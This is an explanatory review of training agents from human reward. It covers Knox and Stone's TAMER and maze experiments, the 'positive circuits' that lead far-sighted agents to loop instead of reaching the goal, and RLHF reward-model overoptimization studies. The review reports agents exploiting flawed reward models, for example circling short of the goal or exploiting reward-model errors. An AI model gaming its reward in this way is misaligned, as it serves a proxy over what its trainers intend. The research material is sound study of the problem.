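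This argument is strongest for low discount factors. Each sweep reduces the largest error in the values to at most γ times its previous size. After 40 sweeps, almost none of the error remains if γ = 0.7, but up to 67% could remain if γ = 0.99. Choosing the right move only requires ranking the moves correctly, which often happens well before the values are accurate. For far-sighted robots, the argument therefore depends more on the short lag that Knox and Stone report than on any guarantee.

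The method also needs a known transition model and a small number of states. A program can sweep through 30 cells 50 times a second, but not through every possible Tetris board.

### Why learning both at once is hard

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards but had not tested this; the virtual dog experiment later gave it some support. Rising standards cause trouble because the agent gets new feedback only on the actions it takes. Suppose a trainer has taught an agent to expect a reward of 1 for its usual move and 0.8 for a slightly worse one. If she becomes stricter and gives the usual move only 0.5, the agent's prediction for that move eventually falls below 0.8. The agent then switches to the worse move, because its prediction for that one still reflects her old standards. It will switch back only after she has judged the worse move by her new standards too.

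Knox and Stone's remedy is to give recent feedback more weight. In the maze, each new label for a move shifted the model's prediction about a fifth of the way towards that label. After 10 more labels for the same move, the old prediction had about 11% of its original influence. The drawback is that old feedback loses influence even when it is still correct.

The agent's policy also determines which errors the trainer can correct. If the model predicts too much reward for an action, the agent will take it, and the trainer can show her disapproval. If the model predicts too little, a greedy agent may avoid the action indefinitely, and the trainer never gets a chance to praise it. Planning makes errors more serious, because an error in one state also changes the value of every state that leads to it. A far-sighted agent can therefore head for a state several moves away because the model wrongly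 predicts high reward there. The trainer can correct this while she is watching, but after she leaves, the agent will keep pursuing the wrongly predicted reward.

### Learning the reward first

Learning the human reward model first, freezing it, and then optimizing the policy avoids some of these problems. The policy has a fixed target, and researchers can test several learning objectives on the same model, as Knox and Stone did with their 19 mountain car trainers. But the new policy may reach states that the trainer never saw, and she is no longer there to correct the model.

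A programmed reward can correct some of the flaws in human reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describe human reward as rich in information but flawed, and programmed reward as flawless but uninformative. In mountain car, for example, the programmed reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top, which defines the goal exactly but doesn't indicate how to reach it.

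They tested eight ways of using a finished human reward model to help Sarsa(λ) learn from the programmed reward. They used two models, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19. Each run lasted 500 attempts, and the table summarizes the total reward per run.

| Method | How it uses predicted human reward | Result compared with Sarsa(λ) alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds it to the programmed reward, with a weight that fades | Better |
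| 2 | Gives it to the agent as an extra input | Worse |
| 3 | Uses it to set the initial action values | Slightly better at best |
| 4 | Adds it to the action values for both learning and choosing, with a fixed weight | Better if initial values were low |
| 5 | Gives the agent the extra option of doing what TAMER would do | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| 6 | Adds it to the action values only when choosing, with a weight that fades | Best overall |
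| 7 | Lets TAMER choose the action, with a probability that fades | Second best |
| 8 | Adds a bonus for reaching states with a higher predicted reward | Little effect |

Method 6 chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w R̂_H(s, a)

The weight w shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so after 100 attempts it is 13% of its original size. DQN-TAMER later used essentially the same rule, but learned both parts at the same time. Because the human reward model is not used to calculate Q, its mistakes have less influence as w shrinks.

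Knox and Stone noticed that the most successful methods nudged the agent towards the trainer's preferences, then gradually stopped doing so. Methods 2, 3 and 5, which altered the agent's inputs, options or initial values at the outset, were among the worst. Sarsa(λ) alone didn't catch up with most of the successful methods even after 1,000 attempts.

The initial action values also mattered. Sarsa(λ) alone learned best when they started at 0, which is better than any real result in mountain car. With human guidance, it nearly always did better when they started at about −120. If every value starts too high, trying an action can only lower its value. The agent tries the trainer's recommended actions first, so their values drop first, and it then has to try all the others.

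Method 8 used the human reward model to compare states instead of actions. Its failure suggests that human reward mainly ranks the actions within a state, which fits the previous section's interpretation of human reward as an advantage. But the trainers had been working with TAMER, which doesn't compare states, and may have adapted their feedback to it.

Knox and Stone reported each method with the best setting they found for it, which makes the failure of methods 2 and 5 more convincing. But the results come from one task and two trainers' models, so the exact ranking of the other methods might well change in another task.

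### The same loop with comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied joint learning to much larger tasks by asking people to compare clips instead of rewarding single actions. While the agent acted and learned to maximize predicted reward, a second process selected pairs of one- to two-second clips for a person to compare, and a third fitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The agent therefore didn't have to wait for an answer, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its behavior.

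Because the reward model kept changing, Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that cope well with such changes. They also asked for comparisons more often at the beginning, when the reward model had the least training. In Atari games, they trained the reward model before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that an untrained model would irreversibly ruin the policy.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no programmed reward existed, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

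Christiano and colleagues then used simulated answers to test what happened if all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the game's real reward, and the comparisons didn't include the clips that would have exposed the mistake. The researchers concluded that people should give feedback throughout training.

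### Old labels for a new policy

Despite that advice, standard RLHF for language models trains the reward model once and then freezes it. The statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a reward model can predict people's choices well on its training data and still fail on the optimized policy's replies.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data from the original policy may not solve this. A reward model that can't match human judgment exactly must trade accuracy on some replies for accuracy on others, and the best trade-off depends on which replies it will score. The replies change as the policy changes, so a model fitted to the old ones is generally no longer the best available, even if it was trained on unlimited labels.

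They retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but give more weight to replies that the current policy is likely to produce. If the current policy is twice as likely as the original to write each of two replies, the comparison between them counts four times as much. This requires no new labels. In a summarization task with a small language model, two rounds of retraining raised the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model.

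Not all of this improvement came from the better reward model. RLHF normally penalizes a policy for moving too far from a reference policy, and Ackermann and colleagues updated that reference at each round. In a separate comparison with one run per method, updating the reference alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Ackermann and colleagues also reduced the differences between the weights so much that a pair of replies a billion times more likely under the current policy would count at most about 2% more. The theory gives a sound reason to update the reward model, but these experiments provide little evidence of how much the reweighting itself helps.

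Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model at every training step, also without new human labels. Their method, SAVE, gives the reward model a second output that estimates the average reward of the current policy's replies to a prompt. SAVE treats replies that score clearly above this average as good examples and those clearly below it as bad ones. Training then pushes the two groups' scores further apart.

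SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. Policies trained with that model also improved, from 51.7% to 54.2% on one test of chatbot quality and from 30.2% to 33.9% on another. These gains are modest. The reward model also scores its own training examples, so if it wrongly gives high scores to long-winded replies, SAVE has no way to detect the error.

### Fresh labels during training

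New comparisons can reveal such errors. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons of the latest policy's replies, retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy again. They used small language models, with a larger reward model as a simulated judge.

In the first round, policies that moved far from the original model scored well with the learned reward model but very badly with the judge. By the fourth round, this gap was much smaller. Fresh comparisons helped even when the researchers trained only on the newest batch, so the improvement didn't depend on a larger training set. But some of the gap remained after four rounds, and most methods improved little after the third.

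Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, although Knox and Stone advise favoring recent feedback. The old answers remained correct because the simulated judge's standards never changed. With people, a designer would have to weigh the benefit of more data against the risk that some of it is out of date.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a better reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already gone wrong. When they continued training from the latest policy in each round, the policy exploited the reward model's errors in the second round and did not recover. Restarting from the original policy each round was safest. Christiano and colleagues had trained their Atari reward models in advance to avoid the same kind of damage.

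*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares four ways to train a language model with nine billion parameters. The first freezes the reward model after training it. The second retrains both the reward model and the policy from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and the third adjusts both after every 64. The fourth also adjusts both after every 64, but selects comparisons on which 100 versions of the reward model disagree most.

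All three methods that updated the reward model did much better than the one that froze it. The fourth needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the frozen reward model achieved with 200,000, but part of that reduction came from choosing more informative questions rather than from updating the model. Christiano and colleagues had also selected clips by disagreement, but this made some tasks harder to learn.

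In earlier versions of the third method, frequent updates caused performance to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to every signal used to train the policy. They also tried learning directly from the comparisons without a reward model, but this worked less well than updating both the reward model and the policy.

A model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices and also scored the final policies, so the size of the saving with real people is unknown. Asghari and colleagues' projection of a thousandfold saving at one million comparisons is even less certain, because it extends curves fitted to at most 200,000 comparisons.

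## Why do far-sighted agents avoid the goal in tasks that end there?

Even with an accurate human reward model, a designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should plan. In 2012, Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, noticed that earlier systems trained by human reward all gave later reward less weight than is usual in reinforcement learning. When a programmer writes the reward, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9, and in tasks that end at a goal it is usually 1. TAMER used 0, Cobot 0.7, and the cake-baking robot and another robot study from 2011 both used 0.75. Two more studies, from 2010 and 2011, used 0.9. Nobody seems to have pointed out the pattern before. Knox and Stone got three of the values by emailing other researchers.

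The prosthetic arm controller was also short-sighted when measured in seconds, despite its γ of 0.99, because each step lasted only 5 milliseconds. A maze robot that moves every 0.8 seconds would need a γ of about 0.2 to discount the future as steeply per second.

Knox and Stone suspected that the cause was the way people give reward, and in particular how much of it is positive.

### Trainers give more reward than punishment

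In the cake-baking study, Thomaz and colleagues found that 69.8% of rewards were positive on average. Most participants (16 of 18, according to Knox and Stone) already favored positive reward in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly. This counts against the researchers' first assumption, that the robot was simply earning more praise as it got better.

Knox and Stone looked for the same tendency in two of their own TAMER studies, in which 27 people had trained Tetris agents and 19 had trained mountain car agents. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear 10 lines a game gave more positive than negative reward.

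Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may treat the robot as a learner who needs encouragement, and several participants said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, people may give up on punishment because it seems to have no effect, since the robot didn't visibly react to it.

A far-sighted agent compares futures of different lengths. If most steps bring positive reward, a longer future brings more in total, so the agent has a reason to avoid the goal, which ends the task. An agent with γ = 0 doesn't have this problem because it only compares the immediate rewards for the actions available in its current state, and adding the same reward to all of them doesn't change its choice.

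### How a loop can be worth more than the goal

A positive circuit is any loop whose human reward adds up to more than zero. The robot in the earlier example, which never reaches its trainer, follows one when it steps back and then forward again. Walking in a circle is another if its total human reward is positive.

With γ = 1, an agent that forever repeats a loop with positive net reward earns infinite total reward, so no finite reward at the goal can make reaching it the better choice.

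With γ below 1, both returns are finite, and the agent's choice depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent is five steps from the goal. Each step towards it earns 1, and then the task ends. The agent could instead enter a loop that earns 0.5 on every step. The two returns are

loop: 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

goal: 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ = (1 − γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

The loop is worth more if 0.5 > 1 − γ⁵, which means γ⁵ > 0.5, or γ above about 0.87.

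| γ | Return from the loop | Return from the route to the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Goal |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 2.77 | Goal |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.10 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4.90 | Loop |
| 1 | Infinite | 5 | Loop |

The trainer in this example gives twice as much reward per step for the right behavior as for the loop, but at γ = 0.9 the agent still chooses the loop. She could try to correct this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal. A bonus of about 1.4 would be enough at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99 she would need about 47, which means pressing the reward key 47 extra times when the agent arrives.

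The threshold also depends on where the loop is. If the agent can find an equally good loop one step from the goal, finishing earns it a further reward of only 1, and the loop is worth more for any γ above 0.5. An agent can follow the right route almost to the end, collecting the reward for each step, and then circle just short of the goal. To the trainer, it would seem to have learned nearly everything but be unable to learn the last step.

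### Nineteen reward models in mountain car

Knox and Stone first tested the idea on the records of the 19 mountain car trainers. For each trainer, they fitted a fixed human reward model to the first 20 attempts in the third session. A new agent then learned from the model's predictions at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1, using a version of Sarsa(λ) that could also look up to three steps ahead. The agent made 4,000 attempts at each setting, and Knox and Stone measured the last 500.

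At a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score by reaching the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Average performance fell as γ rose, while the predicted human reward per attempt increased. For 16 of the 19 trainers, every discount factor that led to the worst score also produced more predicted reward than any that led to a better score. The other three deviated from this pattern by 15% or less.

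So the agents were getting better at collecting predicted reward, and the best way to do that was to stay off the hilltop. The learning curves at γ = 1 support this reading, because the agents did well for a while and then quickly dropped to the worst score. Knox and Stone also watched five of the trainers' agents at γ = 1, and each agent repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

The researchers are more confident about the two ends of the range of discount factors than about the middle. At γ = 1, an agent that has found a positive circuit can't do better by its own learning objective, whatever algorithm it uses. Between the extremes, another algorithm might have found a policy with more reward, and that policy might have done better or worse at the task.

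The larger problem is that all 19 people had trained short-sighted agents, which can't exploit a positive circuit. A trainer who saw a far-sighted agent going back and forth might start to punish it, but the stored models contain no such corrections. On this evidence alone, only trainers of short-sighted agents might create positive circuits.

### Forty-two trainers in the maze

In the second experiment, trainers could correct the agent. Each person trained a VI-TAMER robot live in the episodic version of the web maze, with the discount factor set to one of five values, so the robot's behavior during training followed its own learning objective.

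Knox and Stone recruited 10 people for each discount factor and kept the results of 42 people. Three of those excluded gave almost no feedback, and the other exclusions were mainly due to typing or logging errors. The main measure was whether the robot reached the water all five times before the 300-move limit.

Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone give the success rates only in a chart, but they report Fisher's exact tests, which are suited to small groups, comparing γ = 0 with three of the other settings. The p-values and group sizes fit only one set of counts:

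| γ | Trainers | Robots that arrived five times | Compared with γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 | p = 0.4444 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | p = 0.0325 |
| 0.99 | 7 | Not recoverable | Not reported |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | p = 0.0006 |

The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. The result for γ = 0.9 is weaker and would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for making three comparisons. The experiment provides no real evidence that γ = 0 is better than γ = 0.7.

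These results largely answer the objection to the mountain car experiment. The trainers could see and respond to what their robots were doing, but most of those whose robots used γ = 1 still couldn't get the robot to the water five times.

Some trainers did adapt their feedback. All 10 trainers with γ = 0 gave more positive than negative reward. With γ = 0.7, five of the eight did, two gave more negative reward, and one gave equal amounts. With γ = 0.99 or 1, most trainers gave more negative than positive reward, which earlier studies had not found. One person training a robot with γ = 0.9 reported that the reward key had little effect and only the punishment key worked. Across all five groups, 66.7% of trainers gave mostly positive reward, compared with 45 of 46 (98%) in the TAMER studies.

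Knox and Stone also found that the ratio of positive to negative reward separated success from failure. At each discount factor, every robot that never reached the water had a higher ratio than every robot that did. The threshold between the two groups fell as γ rose, so trainers of more far-sighted robots had to be harsher to succeed. Positive circuits explain why the failing robots had the higher ratios, the reverse of what one would normally expect. A robot that gets a lot of reward away from the goal has a reason to stay there.

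### How common were positive circuits?

Because the maze has only 30 cells, Knox and Stone could check exactly whether each trainer's final reward model contained positive circuits. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models (83.3%). The preview of results in their 2014 article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match the count. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) gives 66.7%, which is apparently the share of trainers whose reward was mostly positive. Both full accounts of the experiment give the count of 35, so this report uses it.

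Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a positive circuit somewhere. All seven trainers who avoided this gave less than 0.63 units of positive reward for every unit of negative reward. One of them trained a robot with γ = 0.7, two with γ = 0.9, two with γ = 0.99 and two with γ = 1.

None of the seven trained a robot with γ = 0, so all 10 trainers in that group created positive circuits. Yet all 10 robots reached the water every time. The same feedback would have kept a robot with γ = 1 from ever finishing. This is probably the experiment's clearest evidence that the problem is the combination of feedback and learning objective, not poor training.

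The figure of 35 may overstate how many trainers rewarded a loop they had seen. The reward model generalized slightly between neighboring cells and included a small constant term in every prediction. Mostly positive feedback would push that term above zero, so the model could predict a little reward for a move the trainer had never judged, such as bumping into a wall. At γ = 1, even a tiny positive prediction is enough to create a positive loop. The robot acts on the model's predictions whether or not they reflect feedback the trainer gave for those moves.

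### The same loops in dog training

Psychologists found positive circuits independently. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path into a house without stepping into the garden. The yard had nine tiles, and the path ran up the left side and along the top to the house. Participants saw every possible move once, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1).

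A dog could go up the path, turn into the garden and come out where it had started in six moves. Participants punished it for entering the garden but rewarded the moves along the path and out of the garden. The total feedback for one lap was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of +1.20. Yet 92% of them said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. They knew that the rewards could outweigh the punishments, but still gave feedback that made the detour worthwhile.

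In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that was scripted to improve over several simulated days. On the last day, the dog walked the loop. By then, people had started to give less reward for correct moves, as if weaning it off treats. Reward for the lap still averaged +0.67 and was positive for 24 of the 37 people.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), analyzed the first group's feedback further. They calculated what a dog with γ = 0.99 would do if it maximized each person's rewards, and for 38 of the 39 people it ended up in a loop. Yet these people's feedback was not positive overall, averaging −0.03 over all the moves. Reward positivity makes positive circuits more likely but isn't necessary for them, because the rewards only have to outweigh the punishments on one loop.

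Sixteen of the 39 people judged mainly whether the dog was on a permitted tile, and they rewarded it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. This made it especially easy for the dog to earn reward by pacing up and down the path.

The 2019 paper also tested whether people would stop rewarding a loop once an agent began to exploit it. In three studies with 180 people each, participants taught a learner that responded to their feedback, a dog in two studies and a child in the third. Four of the six algorithms behind the learner maximized reward, while the other two treated each piece of feedback as a sign of whether the move was correct. People taught all the learners to stay on the path, but those with a reward-maximizing learner were much less likely to get it to enter the goal.

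People did not reduce the reward for moves along the path when the learner exploited it. In the first study, learners that planned ahead received slightly more of this reward than learners that relied on trial and error, and people trained them less successfully. Ho and colleagues conclude that the better an algorithm was at maximizing reward, the harder it was to train. Each session covered only 10 short days, so people might have adapted with more practice. Still, given three studies of this size, it is hard to attribute the failures in the maze to a few unusual trainers.

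### Can a short-sighted agent solve the problem?

The simplest solution is a low discount factor, which Knox and Stone recommend for tasks that end at a goal. But the trainer then has to teach the agent what to do in every part of the task, because a short-sighted agent can't work out a route from a reward at the end.

In 2012, they also suspected that γ = 0 would work best in most tasks that end, whether or not the task has a goal, because TAMER, which uses γ = 0, had worked in Tetris, a soccer game where the agent must keep the ball, and balancing a pole on a cart. But in all three, an attempt ends when the agent fails, so an agent that maximizes future reward has an incentive to keep playing, which is also what the trainer wants. TAMER's success shows that γ = 0 can work in these tasks, not that a higher γ would fail.

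### Can the designer make every reward negative?

If every step's reward is negative, no loop can have a positive total, and the agent does best by finishing quickly. The programmed reward in mountain car works this way. A designer could do the same with human reward by making the two keys send different negative numbers, or by subtracting a constant from the predicted reward of every step. In the earlier example, subtracting 1 would change the loop's reward from 0.5 to −0.5 per step and the route's from 1 to 0, so the route to the goal would have the higher return at any discount factor.

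Knox and Stone reject this because it teaches the agent that ending the task is good, and the designer may not know whether that is true. Suppose a maze also contains a pit that ends the attempt, three moves from the start, while the water is 19 moves away. At −1 per move and γ = 1, the total reward is −3 for the pit and −19 for the water. The robot will jump into the pit unless the trainer adds a punishment of more than 16 for the fall. With only negative reward, she also has no direct way to make one ending attractive and another not. Knox and Stone want trainers to decide which endings count as success.

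Subtracting a constant is also difficult because the designer has to choose it in advance, but trainers express strong approval by pressing a key faster. A constant large enough for one trainer may still leave positive circuits in another trainer's reward.

A time limit doesn't help much either. As Ho and colleagues point out, an agent that knows it has 10 moves can go once round the six-move loop through the garden and then take the four-move path to the house.

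### Can the trainer learn to avoid positive circuits?

A trainer could break a loop by punishing the step back at least as much as she rewards the step forward, or by rewarding only arrival at the goal. Ho and colleagues tested the second approach with a simulated teacher, which gave a large reward for entering the goal from the path and punished moves backwards or into the garden. All six kinds of learner eventually learned the task, so people could in principle have taught it to the reward-maximizing algorithms.

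The participants were free to teach this way and mostly didn't, even with a bonus at stake. Instructions to do so might change that, but neither these studies nor the maze experiment tested them. Rewarding only the arrival also has a drawback in a longer task. In the maze, a robot that starts with no knowledge would have to find the water, 19 moves away, before its trainer could reward it.

### Can the agent get a reward for having finished?

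The remaining option is to have the agent count a constant reward z for every step after the task ends, forever, instead of the usual zero. The program can add the total discounted value of those steps, z / (1 − γ), when the agent reaches the goal. Knox and Stone find this more natural than zero, since an animal that finishes one activity is usually free to seek reward in another.

In the earlier example, the return from the route to the goal becomes

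[(1 − γ⁵) + γ⁵ z] / (1 − γ)

With z = 0.5, this is higher than the loop's 0.5 / (1 − γ) at every γ below 1. With z = 0.2, the loop is still worth more once γ exceeds about 0.91. To keep the goal worth more than any loop at every γ below 1, z has to be at least as high as the reward per step on the best loop. That reward depends on the trainer and isn't known beforehand.

Setting z very high again makes the pit worth more to the agent than the water. Suppose γ = 0.99 and z = 2, so any ending is worth 200 on arrival. From the start, the pit three moves away is worth about 194. The water 19 moves away is worth about 183, even if the trainer gives 1 for every move towards it and nothing for moves towards the pit.

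Knox and Stone made the task continuing instead of testing a fixed reward for finishing. The value of finishing is then the reward the agent expects to get by starting again.

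## What changes when the task continues after the goal?

In the continuing version of the maze, reaching the water sends the robot back to the start. For VI-TAMER, this means changing where one move leads in the transition model. In the episodic version, the final move is worth only the human reward the model predicts for it. In the continuing version, it is worth

R̂_H(s, a) + γ V(start)

As Knox and Stone point out, this is equivalent to giving a reward of z = (1 − γ) V(start) for having finished. The designer no longer has to guess z, because z rises and falls with how generously the trainer rewards the agent.

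### Why a constant no longer matters

Suppose a trainer's reward is higher by a constant c on every step. In a continuing task, every policy collects the extra c forever, which adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

to its return. This amount is the same for all policies, so the best policy stays the best. If the task ends after n steps, the extra return is

c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

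which depends on n. A positive c favors long attempts, and a negative c favors short ones. At γ = 1, the extra return is simply c times n.

When a task ends at the goal, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. For example, a programmed reward might be −1 per step until the goal. Adding 1 makes every reward 0, so all policies become equally good, as Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Centering*. Adding 2 makes every reward +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal.

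Tasks of fixed length are also safe, because n is the same for every attempt. Knox and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from comparisons often make all attempts the same length.

The previous section compared a loop that earns 0.5 per step with a five-step path that earns 1 per step. If the path leads back to its start, the agent earns 1 on every step forever, for a return of 1 / (1 − γ). That is twice the loop's return at any γ below 1.

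| γ | Loop | Path, if the task ends | Path, if it restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 2.77 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 4.10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 4.90 | 100 |

Suppose the trainer adds 1 to every reward. If the task ends at the goal, the loop is now the better choice at any γ above about 0.76, down from about 0.87. If the task restarts instead, the path yields 2 per step and the loop 1.5, so the path is still better.

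The restart doesn't protect against every positive circuit. The argument about constants applies only when reward is higher by the same amount everywhere. An agent will still prefer a loop that earns more per step than the route to the goal. Suppose a trainer gives a single reward of 1 on arrival and nothing along the 19 moves to the water. At γ = 0.99, the return from the start is about 4.8, so any loop that earns more than about 0.048 per step has a higher return.

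### Large values and frequent restarts

A constant can also make learning harder even when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that cycles through three states and earns a reward of 3 on one of the three steps. The states have values of 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92 at γ = 0.8, and 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99 at γ = 0.99. The differences between the states, which determine the choice of action, hardly change. But at γ = 0.99, an algorithm that estimates each value from experience has to learn a much larger number first, and small percentage errors in that number can hide the differences.

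*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) measured the effect with four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. Adding 100 to every reward reduced final performance in 59 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, often severely. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced it in 53. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, a method Naik and colleagues proposed, removed the harm from the added constant and reduced the harm from the higher γ. This correction suits only continuing tasks, because in a task that ends it would change which policy is best.

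These experiments used programmed rewards, and 100 is far more than a trainer tapping a key would normally add to each step. VI-TAMER is also less prone to the problem, because it doesn't have to estimate values from experience.

Counting reward after a restart can also change how much risk an agent takes. In one of Wan and colleagues' tasks, a simulated humanoid had to move forward as fast as possible. The simulator restarted it whenever it was about to fall, with a penalty of 10. With one of the algorithms, agents trained on the continuing version earned a reward of 8.01 per step and needed about 164 restarts in 10,000 steps. Agents trained to count reward only up to a restart earned 6.16 per step and needed 1.4 restarts.

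The first group was better at the continuing task, but a designer who wanted a robot that stays upright would prefer the second. In a separate comparison with the same algorithm, raising the penalty for a restart from 1 to 100 cut the number of restarts from 215 to about two, with almost no loss of other reward. With human reward, the trainer would have to impose that penalty by punishing the bad ending. Knox and Stone later tested this by adding a pit to the maze.

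### A hundred and seven trainers

Knox and Stone repeated their maze experiment with the continuing version to find out whether the restart helps with real trainers. The maze, the instructions, VI-TAMER and the five discount factors stayed the same. They recruited 25 people for each discount factor and kept the results of 107 in total. Sessions now lasted until the robot had reached the water 10 times or made 450 moves, but for the main comparison they again counted only the first five arrivals within 300 moves.

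When the task continued after the goal, robots with any γ below 1 did about equally well, so success no longer fell steadily as γ rose. Those with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first known case in which people consistently succeeded in training a far-sighted agent with live reward.

| γ | Trainers | Robots that arrived five times | Of those, robots that got around a block |
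|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Shown only in a chart | 0 |
| 0.7 | 21 | Shown only in a chart | 0 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 23 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 23 | 12 | 1 |

The last column gives the results of a later test, described below.

No difference in success between any two discount factors was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 came closest, with p = 0.0574. A γ of 1 is a poor choice for a continuing task because returns can be infinite, but 12 of the 23 robots with γ = 1 still succeeded. This was possible because the program had completed only a finite number of sweeps, so its values were finite and it could still compare them.

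The experiment found no significant differences among discount factors below 1, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. With 20 people per group, even 18 successes compared with 12 would give a p-value of about 0.065. The experiment does rule out widespread failure like that in the episodic maze, where only one of seven robots with γ = 1 succeeded.

Knox and Stone ran the two versions at different times with different people, so differences between the participants might explain part of the contrast. Comparing the γ = 0 groups helps test this, because a robot that ignores all future reward behaves the same way in both versions. Those robots succeeded less often in the second experiment, though not significantly (p = 0.289). If anything, the second set of trainers was less skilled, which makes the success at γ = 0.99 more convincing. Knox and Stone also repeated the γ = 0.99 condition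 with 22 new trainers and got similar results.

### Trainers no longer had to be harsh

In the episodic maze, trainers of far-sighted robots had to give more punishment to succeed. In the continuing maze, by contrast, Knox and Stone found almost no relationship between the discount factor γ and how positive successful trainers were, as long as γ was below 1. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.06. It became significantly negative (−0.32) only when they included trainers whose robots used γ = 1.

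Within each group with γ of 0.9 or less, the more successful robots had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward, with correlations above 0.59, as one would expect if trainers praise good behavior. The correlation was also positive at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1, but not significant. When reaching the goal cut off future reward, more praise had gone with failure. This reversal supports the positive-circuit explanation of the earlier failures.

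### Testing the robots away from the route

Even when robots with γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 reach the water about equally often, a designer might still choose far-sighted learning because of what the robot can learn from the trainer. A short-sighted robot can learn only which move to make in each cell, while a far-sighted robot can also learn what the moves are meant to achieve, if the reward contains that information.

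Whether the reward contains information about the goal depends on the trainer. One trainer might give a reward of 1 at the water and 0 everywhere else, which specifies only the goal and leaves the robot to work out the route. Another might give +1 for every move on a preferred route and −1 for every other move, so that the reward describes only the route. Participants' accounts of their own strategies suggest that the second approach is plausible, so Knox and Stone could not assume that the reward contained any information about the goal.

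They therefore tested the robots after training, without further feedback. They included only robots that had reached the water five times within 300 moves, and used everything those robots had learned in the full session.

In the first test, each robot started from 10 different cells off the shortest route and had 100 moves to reach the water. The robot might never have visited some of these cells, so its human reward model might have had no direct feedback about them. Robots with higher discount factors reached the water more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached it from all 10 cells.

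In the second test, Knox and Stone put an obstacle two cells below the water, blocking the shortest route. They also set the predicted reward to 0 for the two moves that had led into the blocked cell, because the trainer had never judged their new effects. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way to the water within 100 moves. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1, while none did at γ = 0 or 0.7.

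Knox and Stone report no significance tests for these counts. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, and just under 0.05 for the difference between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1. Because the groups are so small and there is more than one comparison, the advantage of γ = 0.99 is likely but not certain. Even with γ = 0.99, more than half of the robots failed.

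### What had the robots learned?

The blocked-route test gives better evidence than the first test that the robots had learned something about the goal. A far-sighted robot could pass the first test with only a map and knowledge of the old route, by finding its way back to moves the trainer had rewarded and following them to the water. When that route was blocked, a robot had to assign a high enough value to reaching the water to justify a detour nobody had taught it.

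Even then, the robot may not have valued the water itself. Reaching the water sent it back to the start, where it could collect the reward for the early part of the route again. A robot that valued only this next trip would still go to the water, but it might behave differently if the restart led somewhere else.

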